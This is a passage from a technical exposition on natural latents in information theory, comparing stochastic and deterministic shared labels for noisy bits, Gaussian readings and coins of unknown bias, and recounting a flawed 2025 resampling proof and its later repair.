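| Copy of X | 0 | 0 and 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Wyner's hidden bit | 0 | 0.179 and 0.179 | 0.358 | 0.642 |
| The 95% latent | 0.070 | 0.103 and 0.103 | 0.275 | 1.005 |

One way to produce the 95% latent is to copy X with probability 45%, copy Y with probability 45%, and otherwise flip a fair coin, without recording which was done. Each of these three methods has a total stochastic error of 0.5 on its own, and the mixture would too if the latent included a record of which method was used. Omitting that record almost halves the total.

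To see why, suppose Alice sees a 1. She gives the latent a 90% chance of being 1. If Bob then tells her that he also has a 1, this rises to 95%, and if he has a 0, it falls to 50%. He rarely has a 0 when she has a 1, so on average she learns little from his bit. The extra noise when the observers agree helps by bringing these two probabilities closer together. Without it, the latent would always match the observers' bits when they agree, and its total error would be 0.399.

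However, the 95% latent is twice as bad as a constant when used as a definite label, because the deterministic errors also count the coin flips. Alice and Bob can't remove this randomness by guessing the latent's value, because each one's best guess is the bit they already have, so they would just be copying again.

Wyner's bit belongs to the same family. At q = 0.11, it takes the common value 99.6% of the time when the observers agree and is a coin flip when they differ. The constant is equivalent to a match rate of 50%, which makes the latent pure noise. As the match rate rises from 50%, the total stochastic error falls from 0.5 to a minimum of about 0.275 at a match rate near 95%, then rises again.

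Alfred and Jeremy found this family numerically in January 2026. They then used Mathematica to derive the best match rate as a root of a degree-six polynomial, and showed that no small change to that latent reduces its error. They believed it was the best latent but had not proved it.

The missing step follows from a theorem that already existed. By the chain rule, the total stochastic error of any latent is

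3 I(Λ;X,Y) − 2 I(Λ;X) − 2 I(Λ;Y) + I(X;Y).

So we need the least information that a latent can carry about the pair, given how much it carries about each observation. Gray and Wyner conjectured a formula for this in 1974, for the noisy bit, while studying how to send two correlated sources over one shared channel and two private ones. Yu (2022), in *Gray–Wyner and Mutual Information Regions for Doubly Symmetric Binary Sources*, proved it. Because the region of achievable values is convex and the two observations play symmetric roles, some optimal latent carries equal information about X and Y. For such latents, the formula is attained by a match rate m when the observers agree and a coin flip when they differ. Only m remains to be chosen. If r = (1 − q)m + q/2 is the overall probability that the latent equals Alice's bit, the total is lowest when

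(m/(1 − m))³ = (r/(1 − r))⁴.

At q = 0.11 this gives m = 0.949, so 0.275 is the minimum over all latents, including those with more than two values.

Randomness helps only when q is below ¼. From ¼ upwards, the equation has no solution other than m = ½, and the best randomized latent is no better than a constant. In Alfred and Jeremy's calculations, the best deterministic label for a fair noisy bit was always a constant or a copy, whichever had the lower error. Other deterministic labels can come close. For example, at q = 0.11, a label that is 1 only when both bits are 1 has a total error of 0.509. The ratio of the best deterministic total error to the best randomized one is 1.21 at 1% noise and 1.44 at 5%. It peaks at 1.818 near 11%, then falls to 1.10 at 20% and to 1 from 25% onwards.

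Any universal constant that meets the bounty's terms must therefore be at least 1.818. Alfred and Jeremy looked for distributions that would force it higher. Making one value of X or Y more likely than the other changed their graphs but did not seem to raise the peak. They then let X and Y take three values each. One search procedure proposed joint distributions, and a second looked for the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent for each. After tens of hours of automated search, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but only because the second procedure had got stuck on a poor latent.

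The three-valued result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search stopped at a ratio of 1.79 and missed at least the noisy bit, which reaches 1.818. A three-valued variable whose third value has negligible probability is effectively a bit, so the largest ratio for three values cannot be below 1.818. Alfred and Jeremy also warn that their optimizer gets stuck much more often as the number of values grows, and larger ratios might be expected with more values.

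Alfred and Jeremy tried to turn the pattern into a proof by writing a randomized latent as a mixture of deterministic ones, with no record of which one was used. The redundancy errors of such a mixture are never higher than the average of the errors of the latents in it. The proof needed a limit on how far below that average the mixture's errors can fall, but the limits they obtained were too weak to give any fixed ratio.

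## When both observers measure one continuous quantity

For a noisy bit, the best definite label is either a constant or a copy of the bit, and there are few other options. Continuous measurements allow many more labels, because an observer can round a reading as coarsely or finely as they like.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hang a thermometer in the same room. The temperature varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and each thermometer adds its own independent error. If the temperature and the errors are normally distributed, the readings X and Y are jointly Gaussian, and what they share depends only on their correlation ρ. This correlation is 0.9 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, 0.99 when it is 0.3 °C, and about 0.999 when it is 0.1 °C.

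K is 0 unless ρ is exactly 1, however good the thermometers are. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, a forum post, derives this from Witsenhausen's work, since K can be positive only if the maximal correlation is 1, and the maximal correlation of a Gaussian pair is ρ. The reason is much the same as for noisy bits, with polynomials of degree s in place of products of s bits. The correlation between matching polynomials is ρˢ.

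Randomized latents have the same problem. As with finite tables, a latent with no stochastic redundancy error can convey at most K bits, so here it carries no information about the temperature and explains none of the dependence.

The other two measures have simple formulas:

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

C = ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The forum post credits the second to Xu, Liu and Chen. Both grow without limit as ρ approaches 1, because the readings of better thermometers agree to more decimal places.

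### The missing half bit

The latent that attains C is the room's actual temperature. Once we know it, only the thermometers' own errors remain, and these are independent. In standard units, with W for the temperature and N₁ and N₂ for the errors,

X = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) N₁

Y = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) N₂.

By the sum rule, the two observers' stochastic redundancy errors for any latent with zero mediation error add up to at least C − I, which is log₂(1 + ρ) bits. For the temperature, the two errors are equal and add up to exactly this minimum, so each is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

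We can also get this from the variances. After Alice reads her thermometer, the remaining variance of W is 1 − ρ. If Bob then tells her his reading, it falls to (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Dividing a Gaussian variable's variance by some factor lowers its entropy by half the logarithm of that factor. Here the factor is 1 + ρ, so the entropy falls by ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits, as before.

As ρ approaches 1, the factor approaches 2 and the error approaches half a bit. More accurate thermometers do not remove this error, because averaging two equally good readings halves the variance whether the readings are off by a degree or a millionth of a degree. The error vanishes only when ρ is exactly 1, because the two readings are then identical and X itself can serve as the latent.

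With a noisy bit, Alice could also copy her own observation, and Bob's error was modest. If she copies a continuous reading in full, Bob's error is infinite because he cannot work out the remaining decimal places.

### The trade-off curve

An observer can reduce the redundancy errors by accepting some unexplained dependence between X and Y. We can construct a latent that does this by giving N₁ and N₂ a correlation r between 0 and ρ, and reducing the weight of W so that X and Y keep their overall correlation. W then contributes a share (ρ − r)/(1 − r) of each reading's variance. The thermometers are the same as before, but W is now a less precise version of the temperature, and the readings still have correlation r once we know W.

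This latent has a mediation error of −½ log₂(1 − r²). By the sum rule, each stochastic redundancy error is

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)).

At r = 0 this is the exact temperature, and at r = ρ the latent is a constant.

No other latent lies below this curve. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (Sula and Gastpar, 2019) finds the least information a latent can carry about X and Y when its mediation error is at most a given amount. By the sum rule, a latent that carries the least information for a given mediation error also has the least total redundancy error. The problem was difficult because W need not be Gaussian and the problem is not convex, since a mixture of two latents that each make X and Y independent may not make them independent. The paper replaces the limit on mediation error with a penalty and proves that a Gaussian latent does at least as well as any other under the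 penalty, so only the best Gaussian had to be found. The same method settled a long-standing question about Gray and Wyner's transmission problem for Gaussian sources.

The curve is steepest near r = 0, so the first small increase in tolerance reduces the redundancy error the most. At ρ = 0.99, the readings share 2.83 bits, and explaining all of their dependence leaves each observer with a redundancy error of 0.50 bits. Choosing r = 0.3 leaves 0.07 bits of dependence unexplained and lowers each redundancy error to 0.31 bits.

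Setting r = ρ/(1 + ρ) makes the three errors equal and minimizes the largest of them. As ρ approaches 1, r approaches ½ and each error approaches ½ log₂(4/3), or about 0.21 bits.

The total of the three errors is smallest at r = ½ for every ρ above ½. This minimum is log₂(1 + ρ) − 0.377, which never exceeds 0.623 bits. The table gives all figures in bits.

| ρ | I | C | Each redundancy error with zero mediation error | Each error at the balanced point | Smallest total stochastic error |
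|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.83 | 3.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 4.48 | 5.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When ρ is ½ or less, no latent has a lower total error than a constant. The noisy bit has the same threshold, since randomness stopped helping there at a flip probability q of ¼, where the maximal correlation, 1 − 2q, is also ½.

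The common cause is a form of the hypercontractive inequality, which holds for both kinds of data:

I(Λ;X) + I(Λ;Y) ≤ (1 + ρ) I(Λ;X,Y),

where ρ is the maximal correlation. Substituting this into the formula for the total stochastic error shows that the total is at least I(X;Y) + (1 − 2ρ) I(Λ;X,Y). If ρ is at most ½, the second term cannot be negative, so the total is at least I(X;Y), which is what a constant achieves.

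For stronger correlations the inequality is too weak to give the whole curve. As Sula and Gastpar point out, it only shows that C is at least I/ρ. At ρ = 0.8 this bound is 0.92 bits, well below the true value of 1.58.

### Rounding a reading

All the latents on the curve are random except the constant at its end. Alice can get a definite label by rounding her reading. She can compute this label exactly, which leaves only two errors: Bob may be unsure which way her reading rounded, and X and Y are still somewhat dependent within each rounding interval.

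The next table gives the results for thermometers with errors of 0.1 °C. The last column shows how often the labels match if Bob rounds his own reading the same way. The other figures are in bits.

| Alice rounds to the nearest | Mediation error | Bob's deterministic redundancy error | Total deterministic error | Labels match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 0.03 | 2.58 | 2.61 | 27% |
| 0.5 °C | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1.25 | 77% |
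| 1 °C | 1.14 | 0.37 | 1.51 | 89% |
| No label (a constant) | 4.41 | 0 | 4.41 | 100% |

The half-degree grid is close to the best of these uniform ones. Its intervals are about 3.5 times as wide as the typical gap between the two readings. If the thermometers become ten times as accurate, Alice can make the intervals a tenth as wide, and all the errors stay nearly the same.

As ρ approaches 1, rounding therefore has a total deterministic error of about 1.25 bits, twice the smallest total stochastic error of 0.62 bits. Another label might do better, but rounding is enough to show that the smallest total deterministic error is within a fixed factor of the smallest total stochastic error for every Gaussian pair. When ρ is ½ or less, a constant is optimal and the factor is 1. When ρ is above ½, the smallest total stochastic error is at least 0.21 bits. A constant has a finite error at any ρ below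 1, and rounding's error stays near 1.25 bits as ρ approaches 1, so the smaller of the two errors is bounded, and so is its ratio to the stochastic error.

The general theorem in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* assumes that each observation can take only finitely many values, so it would apply to readings from digital thermometers but not directly to exact Gaussian readings.

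### Many quantities at once

Observers usually share more than one quantity. Suppose two weather stations each record temperature, humidity and wind speed, with correlations between the stations of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. For simplicity, assume the three quantities are independent of one another.

Any pair of jointly Gaussian vectors reduces to a case like this. Canonical correlation analysis first transforms each observer's data so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then rotates each set so that every component correlates with at most one component on the other side. These steps are reversible, so they leave all the information measures unchanged. The result is a list of independent pairs with correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest.

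For these pairs, Sula and Gastpar proved that the best way to divide a fixed mediation error among them is to set a common level r for the correlation left unexplained. Each pair with a correlation above r is left with exactly r, and the latent carries no information about the other pairs. Allowing a larger mediation error raises r, and the latent stops carrying information about the most weakly correlated pairs first.

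*Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) shows how much information the latent must be allowed to leave unexplained before it omits each pair. The weather stations share 2.48 bits in total. If the latent may leave up to 0.20 bits unexplained, it contains all three quantities. Between 0.20 and 1.54 bits, it omits the wind speed, and between 1.54 and 2.48 bits, it contains only the temperature.

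The number of quantities in the latent changes in jumps, but its information about each one changes smoothly. For example, its information about wind speed falls gradually to zero as the allowed error approaches 0.20 bits. If correlations weaken as the stations move apart, a shared concept might both become less precise and lose whole features.

Minimizing the total error leads to a more fixed rule, in which the latent drops every quantity whose correlation is ½ or less, because r = ½ is best for every strong pair. For the weather stations, the smallest total stochastic error is 0.59 bits for temperature, 0.47 for humidity and 0.07 for wind speed, or 1.12 in all. Errors add up across independent pairs, so two observers who share a hundred strong directions may have a total error of around 60 bits.

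The published theorems cover these randomized latents. Sula and Gastpar fully prove the formula for a single pair, the reduction to independent pairs and the common level r. Gastpar and Sula then outline how the link to canonical correlation analysis follows. Neither paper covers definite labels on which both observers agree. But deterministic errors also add across components, so Alice can round each strong component separately and leave out the weak ones. Any factor that works for all single Gaussian pairs therefore works for vectors of any length.

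Gastpar and Sula's method also gives each observer a definite summary of their own data, such as their best estimate of the latent. For Gaussian data, these summaries are the strongest canonical components. Alice's and Bob's summaries of the temperature are similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.95, so Alice and Bob still have to round if they want to write down the same thing.

Outside the Gaussian case, correlations between components can miss what the observers share. In one of Gastpar and Sula's examples, Alice and Bob each have one side of a noisy bit, scrambled with a private coin. Alice sees her coin and whether it matches her side, and Bob sees the same for his. Any two of these four values are independent, so canonical correlation analysis finds nothing. But each observer can undo the scrambling by combining their two values, and the search for common information recovers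 the noisy bit.

### A coin of unknown bias

The missing half bit also appears with non-Gaussian data, such as tosses of the coin used earlier to test the guessing bound. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Alice now sees n tosses, and Bob sees another n. The exact bias has zero mediation error.

The number of heads in a run contains all of the run's information about the bias, as *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) notes for this problem. We can therefore treat X and Y as the two counts. Every pair of counts is possible, so K = 0. The correlation between the counts is n/(n + 2), which approaches 1 as the runs get longer.

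Here every toss provides evidence about the same coin. Long sequences didn't help with noisy bits because each new pair of bits came with its own noise and a new bit to agree on.

For long runs, a 1994 result of Barron and Clarke gives the amount that Bob's run adds to what Alice knows about the bias. As *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) restates it, the extra loss from predicting n observations without knowing the d parameters grows like (d/2) log n, plus terms that approach a constant. Averaged over all possible biases, this extra loss is exactly the information that the observations provide about the parameters. A coin has one parameter, so n tosses provide about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant.

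Bob's run takes Alice from n tosses to 2n. The constant cancels, and she gains

½ log₂(2n) − ½ log₂ n = ½ bit.

With a single toss each, the gain is 0.20 bits. It rises towards half a bit and levels off as the runs get longer. Someone who has seen a thousand tosses learns about as much from a thousand more as someone who has seen a million learns from another million.

For a six-sided die the error is larger. Its six probabilities add up to 1, so it has five free parameters, and given either run, the other still provides about 2.5 bits of information about the die's exact bias.

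*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses such a die as its main example, with two runs of 1,000 rolls. The post describes the bias as an approximately deterministic natural latent if we specify it "to reasonable precision". The exact bias would not qualify.

For the coin, both simple baselines get worse without limit as the runs get longer. A constant has a total error of I(X;Y), which is about ½ log₂ n − 1.1 bits. If Alice copies her number of heads, Bob's error is about ½ log₂ n + 1.1 bits. Copying the whole sequence of tosses would be far worse, at about 0.72 bits per toss. With 1,000 tosses each, the error is 3.9 bits for a constant and 6.1 for a copied count. With a million tosses each, these rise to 8.9 and 11.1.

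Alice can avoid this growth by rounding her fraction of heads to a grid whose intervals are about 3.5 times as wide as the typical gap between the two runs' fractions. With 1,000 tosses, the intervals are about 8 percentage points wide for a nearly fair coin, and narrower for a strongly biased one because its results vary less. On the scale of a single interval, the two estimates behave like Gaussian readings, so the total deterministic error is again about 1.25 bits. With a million tosses, Alice can use intervals about a thirtieth as wide, and the total error stays about the same.

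*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* reaches a related conclusion about which distribution of biases would let us learn the most from a fixed number of tosses. That distribution is concentrated on a finite set of biases, because a finite number of tosses can only distinguish so many different coins. The gaps between these biases shrink to zero as the number of tosses grows.

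### Thirty-two coins

We can see how rounding works by describing the bias with a fixed number of binary digits. A bag holds 32 coins, numbered from 00000 to 11111. The chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it 200 times for Alice and another 200 times for Bob.

Given the full five-digit number, the two runs are independent. But 200 tosses are not enough to identify the coin, so Alice is left with about 1.7 bits of uncertainty, roughly what she would have if she were choosing between three equally likely coins.

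One remedy is to drop the last digits. The first digit shows only whether the coin favours heads or tails, while the first three narrow it down to a group of four neighbouring coins. The table gives approximate errors in bits, each rounded separately.

| Digits kept | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy error for each run | Total deterministic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
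| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Alice and Bob can nearly always agree on the first digit, but it leaves two of the 2.9 shared bits unexplained. All five digits together explain all the shared bits, but using them as a definite label is worse than using a constant. Three digits give the lowest total, and two digits give a total only slightly higher.

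The five-digit number does much better as a stochastic latent. Bob's run adds only about 0.46 bits to what Alice already knows about it, so its total stochastic error is about 0.9 bits. The best rounded label has an error of 1.5 bits, about 1.7 times as much. Most of the uncertainty in the last digits would remain even if Alice and Bob pooled their tosses. Dropping those digits removes that uncertainty and makes mediation only modestly worse.

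With a million tosses, either run would identify the coin almost with certainty, and all the errors of the five-digit number would be close to zero. This is because the biases of neighbouring coins in the bag differ by a fixed amount. When the bias can take any value, there are always other possible coins with biases too close to tell apart, so more tosses only move the uncertainty to later digits.

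### Bits or proportions

Whether a label for the coin counts as a good shared concept depends on how we measure its error. The rounded estimate's total deterministic error stays near 1.25 bits as the runs get longer, and the Gaussian calculation suggests that even the best randomized latent's error stays near 0.62 bits. The strict definition requires all the errors to be small in bits, so a coin of unknown bias never has a very good natural latent, whether deterministic or randomized. For a six-sided die, the same calculation suggests a minimum error of about 3.1 bits.

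The 1.25-bit error does become a smaller fraction of the observers' mutual information as the number of tosses grows. It is about a third with 1,000 tosses each and about a seventh with a million. The fraction keeps falling towards zero, but only as fast as 1/log n.

The probability of disagreement is different from both of these figures. With the grid that minimizes the total error, Alice and Bob still write down different labels almost a quarter of the time, because their estimates often fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Moving the boundaries does not help, since some coins will always lie close to one. Alice and Bob can only have fewer boundaries if they use wider intervals. For 99% agreement, the intervals have to be about 80 times as wide as the typical gap between the two estimates. With a million tosses of a nearly fair coin, this width is still less than 6 percentage points, but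 the label leaves 4.3 of the 8.9 shared bits unexplained.

If the observers narrow the intervals more slowly than their estimates improve, the chance of disagreement and the unexplained share of the mutual information both tend to zero as the number of tosses grows. The number of unexplained bits still grows without limit, so this label gets steadily worse by the measure in the bounty question.

For the coin, a fixed factor of about two seems to be enough if the grid is chosen to minimize the total error. Rounding works here because similar biases lead to similar predictions, so merging neighbouring values loses little. A proof for all distributions cannot rely on rounding, because the best latent may have too few values. For a noisy bit it has only two, and merging them leaves a constant.

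## The proof of 2025 and the step that failed

A reply to *$500 Bounty Problem*, the April 2025 forum post that offered the bounty, called rounding by dropping low-order digits "a good angle of attack". Wentworth and Lorell used a different approach and closed the bounty in August 2025 with their own proof. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that if a latent's mediation error and both stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε, then some definite label has deterministic errors of at most 9ε. They expected to drop stochastic latents almost entirely.

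### Letting Bob draw the latent

The proof first replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′, which Bob draws from P(Λ|Y) using only his own observation Y. Given Y, Alice's observation X provides no further information about Λ′, so I(Λ′;X|Y) is exactly zero.

This resampling could make the other two errors worse, but intuitively it should not make them much worse. If both redundancy errors of Λ are small, Bob's probabilities for the latent are close to Alice's, and both are close to those of someone who sees both feeds. In their companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell formalized this intuition as a lemma: I(Λ′;Y|X) is at most nine times the larger of Λ's two redundancy errors.

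The same lemma also bounds the mediation error. After resampling, the joint distribution is P(Y) P(X|Y) P(Λ|Y), in which X and Λ play the same role. Bob could have produced the same distribution by keeping the latent and redrawing Alice's observation X from P(X|Y). Swapping X and Λ in the lemma therefore shows that I(X;Y|Λ′) is also at most 9ε.

### From a random latent to a label

Λ′ is still random. To remove the randomness, Wentworth and Lorell look for a latent that is at least as good as Λ′ on all three errors and is Pareto-optimal, meaning it cannot be improved on one error without getting worse on another. They argue that such a latent must minimize some weighted sum of the errors, so the derivative of that sum must be zero.

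Because Bob's redundancy error is zero, the resulting equation splits into one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y. The two parts can balance for every pair (x, y) only if both are constant. So if Bob sees some y and considers two values of the latent possible, those two values predict exactly the same distribution for Alice's observation.

Merging two such values doesn't increase any of the errors. Once all of them have been merged, each y is compatible with only one value, so the latent has become a label Γ that Bob can compute exactly. Alice's deterministic redundancy error equals her stochastic error, because Y determines Γ. The label's errors are therefore at most 9ε for Alice, zero for Bob and at most 9ε for mediation.

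The proof shows that a label exists but gives no procedure for finding it.

### Where the nine came from

Each stochastic error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q).

This is the average extra log loss, in bits if the logarithm is base 2, from predicting with Q when the outcomes come from P. Alice's redundancy error, for example, is the extra loss from predicting Λ from X alone when its value depends on both X and Y.

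KL divergence is hard to work with in a proof like this because P can be close to Q and Q close to R while P is very far from R. The lemma's proof was meant to avoid this problem by reducing everything to tiny errors. It replaces Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank, which multiplies every error by p. Any violation of the lemma could then be turned into one with arbitrarily small errors, so proving the lemma for tiny errors would be enough.

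When P and Q are nearly equal, their KL divergence (with natural logarithms) is about twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)². The Hellinger distance is an ordinary straight-line distance between lists of square roots, so the distance between two points is at most the sum of the steps along any path between them. The proof goes from Bob's probabilities for the latent to those of someone with both feeds, then to Alice's, and then to Alice's probabilities for the resampled latent. Each of these three steps is at most √(ε/2) long, so the total distance is at most three times that, and its square is at most nine times the squared bound for one step.

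The last part of this argument is sound, and it proves the lemma for squared Hellinger distance. The mistake is in the switch from KL divergence. Multiplying all the errors by p makes them small only by making the informative values of the latent rare, without bringing P and Q closer in proportion. If P gives one of these values a million times the probability that Q does, that ratio stays the same after the multiplication. For such a value, the KL divergence is about 6.4 times the estimate from Hellinger distance, however small p is, and the discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio increases.

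Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, whose calculations for the noisy bit appeared earlier, found the mistake in October 2025 while trying to improve the factor of nine. A numerical counterexample with a ratio above 10 led them to it. They report that they spent about 20 hours working on the proof to find the flaw and several more days understanding and verifying it. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Gillen recalls spending a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. Calculations in exact arithmetic ruled out numerical error. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood then found cases with probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹ in which the ratio grows without limit.

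### An alarm that almost never rings

A simpler example has the same problem. Alice and Bob each have an alarm. Bob's rings with a tiny probability s. When it does, Alice's rings half the time, and otherwise hers never rings. X records whether Alice's alarm rang, Y records whether Bob's did, and the latent Λ is a copy of X.

This is a good latent. Its mediation error and its redundancy error for Alice are both zero. Bob has 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's alarm when his own rings and none otherwise, so his redundancy error is s bits.

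Now Bob resamples. If his alarm is silent, he writes "silent". If it rings, he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to write "rang" or "silent". With probability s/4, Alice's alarm is silent, Bob's rings, and he writes "rang". Bob gave this result a probability of ½, but Alice, who heard nothing, gave it only about s/4. The KL divergence charges the logarithm of the ratio between the two, log₂(2/s) bits. Adding the smaller contributions from other outcomes, Alice's new error is approximately

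(s/4) (log₂(1/s) + 1.44) bits.

The original error was s bits, so resampling multiplied it by about (log₂(1/s) + 1.44)/4. This factor is 2.0 if Bob's alarm rings one time in a hundred, 5.3 if it rings one time in a million and 10.3 if it rings one time in a trillion. The factor grows without limit as s approaches zero, so no fixed number can replace the nine, even if we also count the original mediation error, which is zero here.

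The lemma assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability, but in this example some have probability zero. That makes no difference, because we can give those combinations probabilities far smaller than s and change the errors as little as we like.

The problem is that the KL divergence D(P‖Q) weights each outcome by its probability under P, so an outcome that is very rare under P has little effect on it, even if Q makes that outcome far more common. With the original latent, "rang" never occurs when Alice's alarm is silent, so a prediction that gives this combination too much probability adds little error. Resampling makes the combination occur, and the new error is averaged over the new distribution, which gives real weight to a case that hardly affected the original errors.

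A computer search could miss the failure because, in this example, the factor exceeds nine only when s is below about one in 25 billion. When Wentworth and Lorell searched numerically before publishing, the largest ratio they found was about 4, measured against the sum of the two redundancy errors. This was below the proof's bound of 4.5, so the search seemed to confirm the proof.

None of this counts against the conjecture that the lemma was supposed to prove. Λ was already a definite label that Alice computed, with a total deterministic error of s bits. The problem came from Bob's coin toss, and nothing would have changed if Alice had done the resampling. Resampling from either side fails for a pair of independent alarm systems with the observers' roles reversed in the second, but there too the original latent is a definite function of the two observations, with an equally small total deterministic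 error.

### A gap in the second half

The noisy bit shows a separate problem with the step from a random latent to a label. Suppose Alice's and Bob's bits differ with probability 0.11, and let Λ be a copy of Bob's bit, flipped with probability 0.11. Bob can sample Λ from his bit alone, so his redundancy error is zero. Alice's redundancy error and the mediation error are both about 0.21 bits.

If the argument were right, some function of Bob's bit would do at least as well on all three errors. But a function of a single bit is either a constant, which has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, or a copy, which has an error of 0.5 bits for Alice. Every combination of values is possible here, as the proof requires, so the failure is not due to a violated assumption.

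The faulty claim is that a latent of this kind must minimize a weighted sum of the errors with positive weights. Suppose Λ also depends very slightly on Alice's bit. A suitable change of size t lowers the weighted sum of the other two errors by an amount proportional to t. Bob's error starts at its minimum of zero, so it rises only in proportion to t². For small enough t, the weighted sum of all three errors therefore falls, whatever the weights. The latent minimizes no such sum, even though no other latent improves on it in all three errors. A correct version of the resampling lemma would not have completed the proof.

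This gap does not refute the conjecture either. The total error is 0.43 bits for the twice-flipped bit and 0.50 bits for a constant. The conjecture allows a fixed factor between the two totals, whereas under the merging argument no error should have increased at all.

### Chaining two predictions

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a related result that does hold for KL divergence, with some help from a language model. Let P be the original joint distribution of X, Y and Λ. Let Q be the distribution after Alice redraws the latent from X, and S the distribution after Bob redraws it from Y. Finally, let R be the distribution in which Bob draws the latent using the probabilities that Q would give him. Then

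D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

In words, the error from applying both approximations in sequence is at most the sum of the errors from applying each to the original latent.

The proof has two steps. First, D(P‖R) equals D(P‖S) + D(S‖R), because S contains Bob's correct probabilities for the original latent. Second, averaging P and Q over the values of X that Bob cannot see gives S and R, and averaging cannot increase a KL divergence. So D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q), and substituting this bound into the first equation gives the result.

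The failed lemma needed a bound on D(Q‖R), in which the resampled distribution comes first. In the chaining result, the original distribution comes first, so outcomes that are common only after resampling get little weight. In the alarm example, where Bob resamples and the roles are reversed, the divergence in the chaining result is about 0.86s bits, below the limit of s.

Wentworth and Lorell also hoped for a general version that would cover other patterns of dependence. Lorell found a numerical counterexample to the most general form, though the cases needed for natural latents still looked plausible. The redundancy result alone does not restore the August proof, because it limits how badly the new probabilities predict the old latent, while the proof depended on how well Alice could predict the new latent.

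### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling lemma using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M, where M = (P + Q)/2 is the midpoint of the two distributions. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure as symmetric and bounded. It never exceeds 1 bit, because M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it.

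If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q and shows us one sample from the chosen distribution, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information that the sample gives us about the coin toss. In an example from dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, one distribution is red or blue with equal probability, and the other is blue or green with equal probability. A red or green sample identifies the distribution and a blue one gives no information, so the divergence is half a bit. The KL divergence between the same two distributions is infinite, because each includes a colour that has zero probability under the other.

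The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so Lorell could add up the steps of a path without first making the errors tiny. Suppose Λ has Jensen–Shannon redundancy errors a for Alice and b for Bob and a mediation error m. If Bob resamples, his new error is zero, Alice's is at most (√a + 2√b)², and the mediation error is at most (√m + 2√b)². When the three original errors are equal, both bounds are nine times the original error, the same factor as in the failed lemma.

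The alarms are no longer a problem under this measure. Bob's error before resampling is about 0.31s bits, and Alice's error afterwards is about 0.28s bits, however rarely the alarm rings. Alice may be very wrong about a rare case, but her error in each such case is at most 1 bit.

That limit is also the main drawback of the change, because the Jensen–Shannon error can show that something is unexplained but barely reflects how much. Suppose Alice and Bob see identical random strings and the latent is a constant. The KL mediation error is 10 bits for 10-bit strings and 100 bits for 100-bit strings, while the Jensen–Shannon errors are 0.99 bits and almost exactly 1 bit.

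Using Jensen–Shannon divergence also breaks the link with mutual information and entropy. The identity relating stochastic and deterministic errors no longer applies, nor does the sum rule, and a small Jensen–Shannon error does not guarantee a small error in the original sense. Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure throughout the theory and wanted a better reason for choosing a measure than that it made a proof work. A commenter objected to treating the asymmetry of KL divergence as a defect, because KL divergence is meant to measure the loss from using a false distribution in place of the true one.

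Alfred and Jeremy believed the conjecture partly because of the Jensen–Shannon result. That evidence is indirect, since the lemma produces a latent that Bob can draw alone but not one whose value he knows. Their own numerical searches bear more directly on the bounty question, because the best deterministic error stayed within a factor of two of the best stochastic error.

Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the August argument, and *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now opens with a notice to that effect. In January 2026, Alfred and Jeremy wrote that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two, and it was settled seven months later.

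## The machine-checked theorem of 2026

David Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture on 11 August 2026, and the notice at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to it. The theorem concerns observations X and Y that each have finitely many possible values. There is a universal constant c such that, for every joint distribution of X and Y, some definite label Γ satisfies

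I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ c [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)]

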